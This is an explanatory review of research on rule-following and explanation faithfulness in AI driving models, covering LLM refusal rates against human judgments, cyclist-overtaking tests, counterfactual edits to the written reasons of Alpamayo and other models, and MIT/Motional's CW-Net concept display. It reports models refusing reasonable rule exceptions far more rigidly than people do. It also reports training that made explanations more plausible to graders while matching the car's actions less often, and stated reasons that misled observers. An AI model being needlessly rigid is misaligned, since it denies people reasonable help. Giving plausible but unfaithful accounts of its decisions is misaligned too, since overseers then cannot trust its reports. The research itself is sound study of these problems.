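The gap is smallest when a model refuses as often as people do. If 60% of people refuse a request, a model that always refuses has a gap of 40 points, although it agrees with the majority every time. A model that refuses at random 60% of the time has a gap of zero. Matching the split in this way may be the right goal for a survey, but a car that crossed a solid line in a random 40% of identical situations would be hard to defend to a passenger or a court.

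The researchers ran the original GPT-4o at a setting that makes its answers nearly the same each time, but ran the fine-tuned models at a setting that lets answers vary, so some of the improvement could come from added randomness. When they also ran the fine-tuned models at the less variable setting, the GPT-4o model trained on yes/no answers refused 54.2% of requests and the Gemini model trained the same way refused 61.7%, both much less than the original models. The training had therefore made the models more lenient, but the check doesn't show how much of the improvement came from randomness.

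Another problem with the test is that the same 303 people supplied both the training examples and the refusal rates used for comparison. A model could therefore do well by learning these particular people's views about flour.

### Transfer to new situations

To test whether training on one scenario helps with the others, the researchers took the five GPT-4o models that had learned from explanations, each from a single scenario, and tried each one on the nine it had not seen. The average gap was 24.5 points, worse than the 15.9 on familiar scenarios but far better than the original model's gap of more than 42. According to the first version of the study, training GPT-4o on yes/no answers did not carry over in this way. If that result holds for other models, it would be a stronger argument for training on explanations than the scores on familiar scenarios.

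A model could also narrow the gap by answering yes more often, regardless of the details. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the six levels, comparing the model's answer about flour at $10.01, for instance, with people's answers about flour at $20. There are $6! = 720$ ways to order the levels. If the model were only answering yes more often, the shuffled comparisons would fit about as well as the real one. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, the real order fitted better than practically all the others, so the models had learned at least something about which exceptions people find reasonable.

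For a car, transfer could be a hazard as well as a benefit. An engineer who trains a model to make more exceptions to parking restrictions would want to know whether it also makes more exceptions to red lights. The average gap doesn't show this, because it counts wrongly granting an exception and wrongly refusing one as equally bad, even though wrongly passing a stopped school bus is plainly worse than waiting behind it unnecessarily.

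The researchers accept that people sometimes want strictness. They note that professionals may follow policy more closely than the laypeople they surveyed, and they leave open how a model should balance following instructions against common sense. Waymo's cars needed to be stricter around stopped school buses, so making them more lenient in general would have been the wrong fix.

Training a driving model in this way would also require better explanations than most driving datasets contain. In the flour experiment, people explained decisions they had made a moment earlier. The nearest equivalent on the road would be to ask drivers, soon after they cross a line, why they did it. Even then, as the stockings experiment showed, some would sincerely give the wrong reason. Their answers might still be useful for teaching a car which crossings people consider justified.

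These results all come from 2024 and 2025 models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are well behind current ones. Newer models may do better, but o1 and o3-mini were already good at reasoning, so greater ability alone may not be enough to make models less rigid.

### Overtaking a cyclist across a double line

The ten scenarios contain no images and only one driving decision. Suryana and colleagues tested models on a traffic scene based on a video in which a Tesla follows a cyclist for a long time on a narrow road. Double solid yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty. The model must choose between overtaking and staying behind. Experts had already considered this double-line case, and a clear majority favoured overtaking.

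The team used three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each received an image from the CARLA simulator and written details such as the speeds, the distance to the cyclist and how long the car had been following (24 seconds). In half of the comparison, the instructions also contained 13 kinds of reason the experts had mentioned, including safety, obeying rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The instructions put avoiding physical harm first and gave principles for weighing the other reasons when they conflict, but did not specify whether to overtake.

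The team ran each version 30 times. These are the numbers of runs in which the model chose to overtake:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model overtook, even when the team told it to think step by step or compare the options. The flour experiment found the same rigidity. With the reasons, GPT-4.1 overtook in most runs. In a later round of 360 runs, all of its explanations included the fact that crossing the line was illegal, so it had not overlooked the law.

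Written reasons worked here, although telling GPT-4o to use an ethical framework had failed. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed. But the instructions here listed considerations that can compete with a rule and explained how to weigh them, while the ethical instructions only named a way of thinking.

The result is also harder to interpret because the team always supplied all 13 reasons together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The team also didn't test a control list, such as an equally long list of reasons for obeying road markings. The list may have worked mainly by signalling that the model was allowed to break a rule. The team introduces its method as a test of whether human reasons causally influence decisions, but later claims only a systematic association. That seems a little too cautious about the effect of the instructions, since adding them to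 otherwise identical prompts did change the decisions, but the caution is appropriate about whether the model used them as reasons.

### Decisions that depend on the length of the answer

The team next varied the traffic and the length of the explanation that GPT-4.1 had to write. With the instruction to compare both options, it overtook in these shares of 30 runs:

| Scene | Explanation of any length | A few sentences |
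|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle, 8.5 seconds away | 93% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind, nothing oncoming | 40% | 3% |

With no limit on how much it could write, the model overtook more often with an oncoming vehicle than on an empty road. Drivers in real traffic typically overtake cyclists with about 3.3 seconds to spare, so overtaking with a gap of 8.5 seconds is not reckless, but an oncoming vehicle is hardly a reason to prefer it. The team counts the 93% as agreement with the experts, although the experts' recommendation was for a road with no oncoming traffic.

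With short explanations, the model responded sensibly to the oncoming vehicle. But on a road with no oncoming traffic, adding a vehicle behind the car reduced the overtaking rate from 97% to 3%.

In its main test, the team kept the oncoming vehicle and varied five things: the time to a collision with it (from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds), whether there was a vehicle behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds), and the length of the explanation. That made 120 combinations, with 30 runs of each. The team then fitted a logistic regression for the probability $p$ of overtaking:

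$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,T + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L.$$

$T$ is the time to collision and $F$ is the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $B$ is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, $U$ is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and $L$ is 1 if the explanation must be short. Otherwise, each is 0.

When all five variables are 0, the probability of overtaking is 12.4%. Raising the time to collision to 8.5 seconds increases it to 74.3%, as one would hope. A vehicle behind raises it from 12.4% to 34.9%, although on the empty road such a vehicle lowered it. A passenger in a hurry lowers it to 5.6%, and the time spent following the cyclist makes no significant difference. The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was weighing the reasons it had received, because those included efficiency and comfort, which should have counted for more after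 a longer wait.

The length of the explanation has the largest coefficient. With 8.5 seconds to spare, asking for a few sentences instead of a longer explanation reduces the probability of overtaking from 74.3% to about 4%, even though the road conditions are the same. An engineer who shortened the explanations to make them easier for passengers to read could unknowingly change how the car drives. Perhaps a longer explanation gives the model room to generate reasons for an exception to the rule, or perhaps a request for brevity makes it drive more cautiously. Determining whether a driving model's written reasons produce its trajectory requires a different kind of test.

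These findings cover only the GPT-4.1 family in a single kind of scene. GPT-5.2 was available at the time, but the team left it out because of cost and limited access. The method works with any model that accepts images and text, and the code is public, so repeating the test on a current model should be fairly easy.

Speed is a more basic obstacle. With no limit on the length of its answers, GPT-4.1 took nearly 20 seconds on average to respond when there was oncoming traffic. A vehicle 8.5 seconds away at the start would have gone past before the model decided whether there was time to overtake. Short answers took about 5 seconds, so the team used those when it connected the model to a moving car in the simulator. The car matched the cyclist's speed while it waited for each decision, then overtook if the road was empty and stayed behind if a vehicle was coming.

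## Driving models that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model that drives a car has to write its reasons and plan a trajectory much faster than GPT-4.1 decided about the cyclist. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that does this in about a tenth of a second. The model might write that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane, and then output a trajectory. The written reason appears to be the cause of the manoeuvre. In 2026, two research teams tested how far such reasons can be trusted.

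### From captions to a chain of causation

Early driving models with language mostly described the scene. They learned to write from collections such as the Berkeley dashcam explanations. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that such descriptions can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. Later projects, such as DriveGPT4, used language models to produce richer text.

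NVIDIA's team found several faults in this material. Some explanations only advised the driver to be cautious, without naming an action. Others cited background facts irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Some gave causes that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole video before writing.

The team's solution is a format it calls a chain of causation, which links a driving decision to its causes. In the released models, each chain is a single sentence. The decision comes from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping at a red light.

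To label a clip, an annotator first watches two seconds of video and notes anything that might affect the driving. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the first decision the driver made, and explains it using only those notes and any route instructions or traffic signals. The list of possible decisions includes briefly crossing a lane line to get around an obstruction. But annotators discard clips of illegal driving, so a driver who crosses a solid line to pass a parked van may never appear in the training data.

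People label only about a tenth of the clips, and language models such as GPT-5 label the rest. The models' input also includes the next six seconds and the path the car took. Although their instructions limit them to causes in the first two seconds, they infer the driver's reasons with information about what the driver did.

GPT-5 also helped to check the labels by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 of them, and its answers matched people's 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels are reasonable, but nobody asked the drivers to confirm them.

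### Two routes to the trajectory

NVIDIA first trained the model on driving data from an 80,000-hour collection recorded in 25 countries, then on 700,000 clips with chains of causation. On the road, the model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes its sentence, and passes all three to a second network that produces the trajectory.

This second network, the trajectory decoder, works by a method called flow matching. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and curvature over the next six seconds or so, then corrects them in small steps:

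$$u_{t+\delta} = u_t + \delta\, v(u_t, o, c).$$

Here $u_t$ is the unfinished plan, $o$ stands for the images and recent motion, $c$ is the written reason, and $v$ is the correction the network has learned to make. With $\delta = 0.1$, ten steps turn the random values into a drivable plan.

The correction depends on both $o$ and $c$, so the sentence can influence the driving but doesn't have to. If a pedestrian steps out, the decoder can brake because the sentence mentions a pedestrian or because the images show one. When the sentence and the images agree, the trajectory looks the same either way.

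### What the sentence adds to the driving

NVIDIA compared models trained on the same clips, with and without written reasons. Each model proposed six trajectories per scene, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. In difficult scenes, this distance was 0.994 metres for the model that output only trajectories and 0.868 metres, about 12% less, for the one that also wrote its reasons.

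A third model wrote simple descriptions of the manoeuvre, such as "gentle decelerate", with no reasons. It was off by 0.928 metres. About half the improvement therefore came from naming the manoeuvre, and the rest from the fuller sentence.

The team also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, down from 17%. NVIDIA reports a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users, but the rate fell only from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene, with margins of error of 3 and 2 percentage points.

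After training on labelled clips, the model still often wrote sentences that did not match its trajectories. In one example, it wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA tried to fix this by training a small version of the model with reinforcement learning. One reward came from a language model that graded each sentence from 0 to 5 against the reference label. Another came from a program that checked whether the trajectory carried out the manoeuvre in the sentence.

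| Training | Grade for reasons | Sentence matches trajectory | Distance from driver's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the team rewarded only the reasons, the sentences got much better grades but matched the car's trajectory less often. The grade measures agreement with what an onlooker wrote, so the higher grades meant that the explanations had become more plausible. A developer who looked only at the grades would have thought the explanations had improved and missed the weaker match with the trajectory.

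Rewarding the model when its sentence matched its trajectory fixed the mismatch and also improved the trajectories. But a match doesn't show that the sentence caused the trajectory, because the model could have derived both from the images. Testing this requires changing the sentence and checking whether the trajectory changes.

### Editing the model's reasons

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and two models from other groups, AutoVLA and ORION. According to the team, the R1 version they used was trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it.

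For each scene, the team let the model write its reasons, edited them, and had the model plan a trajectory from the edited text and the same images. Two of the edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with an equal length of dots and line breaks.

The other three edits produced a wrong decision. For a "mistake", a language model rewrote the decision, for example changing a nudge to the left around a truck into a nudge to the right. For a "negation", a fixed template reversed the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the path was clear. A "swap" replaced the decision with one from another scene.

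A model might react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. To allow for this, the team also had each model plan from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. If $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit $T$ is

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}}),$$

where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory from the model's own text, $a_T$ the one from the edited text and $a_{\text{para}}$ the one from the paraphrase. If a mistake moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

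Finally, the team blanked the camera images and measured how far that moved the path. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of this distance, calculated from the team's results. DriveLM (799 test scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349) are collections of recorded driving.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Dots | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Shift with blanked cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
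| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed more when text was missing than when it was wrong. ORION's path changed slightly less when the text contained a mistake than when it was paraphrased. This is less surprising for ORION than for the others, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the written words. AutoVLA's results were similar on both sets of scenes, so they do not depend on one set.

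Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in response to all three kinds of wrong decision, so the text it writes affects its driving. But deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, most likely because the decoder can usually get enough information from the images. Accurate text therefore adds little, although a false sentence can still move the car off its original path.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and driving is often weak. Their comparison with blanked cameras may understate the link, because blanking removes the whole road while an edit changes one decision. The effect in metres is also hard to judge without knowing what the new decision required. Alpamayo-1.5's path moved by 0.64 metres on average after an edit introduced a mistake, which would be ample for a small shift within a lane. But if a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes steadily to a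 stop in four seconds instead of driving on, the two paths are about 14 metres apart on average over six seconds. An average over all kinds of decision can't show whether the car followed the edited text.

A car should also resist some of these edits for safety. If somebody replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in view, the car should stop. If it follows the false text instead, the text must have some influence on its trajectory. Stopping shows only that the text could not override the images, and the text may still contribute when the two agree.

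### Left, right and the path taken

The team also checked the unedited output to see whether the trajectory ended up on the left or right when the model wrote that the car would move that way. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

Alpamayo's figures are very poor, but the test may understate how well its sentences match its driving. Many of the sentences are about nudges, which NVIDIA defines as brief shifts after which the car returns to its position. A car that nudges left on a road curving right will end up to the right of where it was first pointing. Measuring how far the car moved from the centre of its lane would be a better test. The result still shows that a passenger couldn't use the sentence to predict which side the car will end up on.

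The text AutoVLA writes usually gives the right direction, but changing the decision in the text has little effect on the path. Both the text and the path may follow the driving instructions that AutoVLA receives, in which case the text describes the manoeuvre well without causing it.

### Erasing the truck

In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the images but not the text. When a model gave an object as its reason, such as a stopped truck, they used an image-editing program to erase the object, its shadow and its reflections from every frame. The model then wrote new reasons and planned a new trajectory. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA.

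None of the new reasons cited the erased object, which is encouraging because it shows the models were not just repeating stock phrases about trucks. The trajectories were less reliable. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that the car should nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that the car should nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory hardly changed.

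The team inspected the results by hand and does not report how often this happened, so the example shows that a mismatch is possible but not that it is common. Checking that the text no longer mentions an erased truck is also a fairly weak test. The trajectory is the most useful result for explaining a particular decision. If the car no longer moves over once the truck is gone, the truck was a cause of the manoeuvre, whether or not the sentence influenced it. An engineer could also erase something irrelevant, such as a parked car on the far side of the road, to check that the editing itself did not change the path.

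### Reasoning as a by-product

In 2025, Xurui Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning in such models is "a byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of planning. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained several versions of its own driving models, leaving out the written reasoning, the images or some background information supplied as text. Planning stayed good without the reasoning, and even without the images, but got worse without the background text.

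This shows that a model can learn to plan well without writing reasons. The version trained to write reasons is a different model, so the result doesn't show that it ignores them.

Editing the reasons that a trained model writes tests the hypothesis more directly, and the results differ by model. ORION nearly fits the hypothesis. Alpamayo-1.5 does not, because changing the meaning of its text changes its path. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture but reacted clearly to only one kind of wrong decision. Manalu's team says the two Alpamayo models differ in their later training, so reinforcement learning may have tied Alpamayo-1.5's text more closely to its driving. If so, the separation between reasoning and planning comes partly from how developers train these models, and they could reduce it.

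### Better driving, with or without better reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether reasons and driving improve together. The team used 200 scenes to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. The team then checked which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

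The sideways accuracy of the path improved most reliably when the reasons also improved, but it often improved when the reasons were no better, and sometimes when they were worse. When the two versions gave similar reasons, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not those reasons fitted the scene. The team calls the connection weak and inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes split into several small groups. A comparison like this can show whether two things tend to change together, but not what caused any particular trajectory.

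The team calls reasoning functional if it makes the driving better, and points out that functional reasoning need not be faithful.

### Five checks and a proof

To make faithfulness something they could train for, Foutter and colleagues split each reasoning trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre. The trajectory comes last. They check five things:

1. The description fits the camera image.
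2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The trajectory also fits the justification.

The fifth check is meant to catch a trajectory that fits a brief label such as "keep lane" but conflicts with the fuller justification, for example by speeding up when the justification describes slowing for a cyclist.

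If $R_i$ is 1 when check $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the consistency of the whole trace is

$$F = R_1 R_2 R_3 R_4 R_5,$$

so a single failure makes it 0.

The team's definition of faithfulness requires much more than passing these checks. Each step must depend only on the one before, so the image can affect the trajectory only through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right.

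The team argues that every faithful model in this sense passes all five checks if the judge is perfect. Each step comes entirely from the previous one, so the two must be consistent. The fifth check compares the justification directly with the trajectory. These must also agree, because the justification affects the trajectory only through the manoeuvre. All five values, and therefore $F$, equal 1.

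A model could compute its trajectory straight from the image and separately write a matching explanation. That explanation would pass every consistency check even though it played no part in the decision. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and the team says plainly that passing the checks does not certify a model.

Even the first half of the proof assumes that a step produced from the previous one will agree with it, which isn't always true. When a car mistakes a plastic bag for a child, "slowing for a child" faithfully reports the misreading but fails the first check, because there is no child in the image. Failing the fourth check is stronger evidence against a trace than failing the first, because "yield" is a poor explanation of a trajectory that doesn't slow down.

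No practical car is likely to meet the strict definition either. A decoder that received only the words "yield, keep lane" could not locate the lane. It needs the image for such details, but whether the image also determines the decision is an open question.

### Training for consistency

Foutter's team trained a small model called Pinocchio to carry out the five checks. They used 40,000 traces, some with deliberate errors, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

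The researchers then used Pinocchio to train a driving model by reinforcement learning. Apart from a term for following the required format, the reward was

$$-\text{ADE} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log c_i,$$

where ADE is the average distance from the human driver's path and $c_i$ is the probability Pinocchio gives that check $i$ succeeds. A check with a probability of 0.9 costs the model about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3.

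The team compared this with training on trajectory accuracy alone, and with a reward for agreeing with reference reasons, similar to NVIDIA's. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where none of the training data came from:

| Reward | All five checks passed | Description fits image | Trajectory fits manoeuvre | Distance from driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory accuracy | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 4.17 m |
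| Agreement with reference reasons | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 4.32 m |

The paper's headline gains in faithfulness of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences in the first column of results. They measure consistency, which the team's own proof shows is not enough for faithfulness. Gemini supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also judged the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The link between text and trajectory, which matters most here, improved, but the descriptions of the scene were worse than with the reference reasons.

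Rewarding accurate trajectories alone raised the share of fully consistent traces from 27.7% to 43.4%. Training the model directly to give reasons that match its driving raised it more.

The most interesting claim is that consistency helps in rare situations. The team took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add hazards such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasons and its trajectory in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three. The team calls the results a directional signal, but a difference of two scenes may be too small to support even that.

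Considered separately, the model's trajectories responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its reasons did so in only 18.2%. In at least some scenes, then, the car reacted suitably to a hazard that its reasons did not deal with, so a passenger reading them would not have learned why it reacted.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

The evidence on language models in general is more favourable to written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model decides that a patient has heart disease and gives age as the main reason, an observer who reads this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

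The team had other language models act as observers. Each saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the observer's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the score is $0.08 / 0.30$, or about 27%.

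Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped on average. Some of this benefit may come from any plausible explanation, whoever writes it, so the team also tried explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. The difference is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, although most of the benefit came from information an outsider could supply.

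Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. Scores were lowest, averaging 6%, for questions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In one, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was that it would not take active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

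Most of the other questions were short written profiles of patients, employees or bank customers, so the results may not carry over to models that drive. But the same test would be easy to set up for a driving model. An observer could read the reason for a lane change, predict what the car would do without the truck, and compare the prediction with a rerun. A good score would show that the stated reason is useful to a passenger or an engineer, even if it doesn't cause the trajectory. It would not rule out bad surprises, because the test measures an average, and Mayne and colleagues note that this may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

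### Reasons as a training aid

A reasoning trace can also be worth having just because it makes the car drive better. Learning to write "yield to the cyclist" may force a network to attend to cyclists, which can improve the trajectory even if the sentence itself has no effect while the car is driving. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid that the finished model no longer needs. NVIDIA's gains in accuracy are consistent with this, as is the finding that Alpamayo-1.5 plans much the same path without its text.

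Words are also poorly suited to planning. Tang's team points out that a bin and a stalled car are very different in language but much the same to a car that has to avoid them. Some newer models therefore reason in predicted images or internal numbers. In one comparison reported in the survey, a model called OneVL used six internal positions in place of written reasoning. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 and 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasons.

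Speed is also a reason to drop the explanation in Alpamayo-R1, which spends 70 of its 99 milliseconds writing it. A developer could train the model with written reasons and then stop it from writing them on the road, which would make the car respond faster but leave passengers with no explanation to read.

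## Explanations by concept, tested in a real car

Written explanations take time to produce, and the car's trajectory may barely depend on them. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which replaces sentences with named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and makes the planner choose its trajectory from them. *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. The researchers, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, believe they are the first to show, on a real self-driving car, that people can understand and use explanations built into a trained planner.

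### Wrapping a planner

Motional's planner is a trained network that turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene, then scores possible trajectories and picks one. The summary is a list of unlabeled numbers, so an engineer learns very little from reading it.

CW-Net adds a step between the summary and the decision:

$$x \to z \to c \to y.$$

Here $x$ is the sensor data, $z$ the internal summary, $c$ a set of concept values and $y$ the chosen trajectory. The original planner goes straight from $z$ to $y$. Building the wrapped version takes four steps:

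1. Engineers keep the trained planner as far as $z$ and leave that part unchanged.
2. They add a classifier that turns $z$ into one number per concept, for instance 0.9 for "close to cyclist" if it is nearly certain.
3. They add a new final stage that scores trajectories using the concept values.
4. They train the added parts to recognise the concepts and to copy the original planner's decisions.

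The team had 130 million examples of driving scenes for training, each with several concept labels, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The car displays the concept values while it drives.

The team calls the explanations causally faithful because of CW-Net's third and final step. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, Tomov (2026) writes that this step acts only on the concepts. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory decoder, by contrast, also receives the camera images. CW-Net therefore comes close to meeting the strict definition of faithfulness that Foutter's team proposed.

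Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms, although forcing every decision through a few concepts could easily make a car drive worse. The difference is small, but rare failures can be serious and still barely change an average. For example, a planner that ignored every police officer at a red light would lose far less than 1% on most benchmarks.

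CW-Net keeps the original planner up to $z$ but uses a new final stage, so MIT AeroAstro's statement that it leaves the original model unaltered is only partly true. The concepts explain the car's decisions if this wrapped planner is driving. But if a company let the original planner drive and ran the wrapped one alongside it, the concepts would explain a close imitation, and the two might differ in the odd situations that people ask about.

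### A traffic cone and a cyclist

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver on board. The car used an early experimental planner with known gaps, partly so the team could see whether the concepts would reveal those gaps.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data, and that the explanation helped the team understand, predict and eventually fix the problem.

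Removing the cone was a proper counterfactual test, and it ruled out the cone as the cause of the stop. The evidence that the imaginary vehicle caused it is weaker. In the training data, cars that brake on a clear road are presumably often approaching a stopped vehicle, so the concept might activate because the planner is about to brake for some other reason. The equivalent test would be to set the concept's value to zero, rerun the final stage and see whether the car still stops.

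In the other, more worrying case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist on a private track, and the driver took this as a sign that it had dealt with the cyclist properly. But the driver then noticed that the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup braking system had stopped the car each time.

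Accounts of the cause differ slightly. MIT AeroAstro writes that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system did detect the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive that information. Tomov's account matches the second version.

To a bystander, the car behaved perfectly. The explanation "The car stopped because there was a cyclist" would have been loosely true, since the backup system was reacting to the cyclist. But it would have given the driver false confidence in the planner, which has to slow the car early enough that the backup is never needed.

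The absence was a more useful clue here than a high value would have been, because a planner can't act on information it never received. A high value would have shown only that the information was present, and the final stage might still have given it little weight.

### When the label is wrong

Interpreting a missing concept this way depends on how well the classifier recognises that concept when it is present. MIT AeroAstro says the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many settings, but The Rundown notes classification errors in the paper's supplementary results. A driver should therefore not treat the display as a reliable description of the road.

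An explanation can be faithful even when its label is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a plastic bag for a child, "slowing for a child" is still the reason the car slowed, because the final stage uses whatever value the classifier gives it. However, a classifier error can now cause a mistake that the original planner would not have made.

### Whether the displayed concept did the work

Sending every decision through the concepts guarantees that they jointly determine the trajectory. It does not guarantee that the concept with the highest value on the display had much effect. Suppose the final stage adds up weighted concepts to decide whether to brake, with these invented numbers:

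| Concept | Value on display | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to cyclist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

The driver sees a strong signal for the cyclist and a weak one for the vehicle, but the vehicle accounts for 87% of the push towards braking. The design alone does not support Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it and the car can name that concept.

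Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* that a concept can be active alongside a decision without causing it. In their example, a car's "passenger pickup" concept is active but doesn't affect what the car does. They group CW-Net with methods that typically lack a formal analysis of cause and effect. Julie Shah, one of the senior researchers on CW-Net, is also on their team.

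The team's own version, CCW-Net, trains the concepts to have the right effects. Write $h$ for the final stage, $h(0)$ for its output when every concept is off, and $\Delta_j$ for the change when only concept $j$ is switched on. The training has three main aims:

- **Necessity:** changing a concept that doesn't apply should leave the output alone.
- **Sufficiency:** the concepts that do apply should be enough to produce the expert's action $Y$, so that $h(0) + \sum_{j\,\text{active}} \Delta_j = Y$.
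- **Independence:** the separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their combined effect.

The team tested CCW-Net on aircraft control, on identifying birds in photographs, and on CarRacing, a simple game in which a network drives round a track and exactly one of three concepts (left, right and straight) applies at any moment. All three tasks are very different from Motional's planner, but the team's method for measuring how much of a model's output each concept causes also works on other models that decide through concepts. A developer who wants a display to name the main cause therefore has a training goal and a way to check the result.

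### Predicting what the car will do

The track tests are individual cases, so the *Nature* paper also includes two online experiments that tested whether people could anticipate the vehicle's behaviour. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and the other used data from 99 people who had passed attention checks. The larger study used scenes recorded in Las Vegas to compare the concepts with a display of speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

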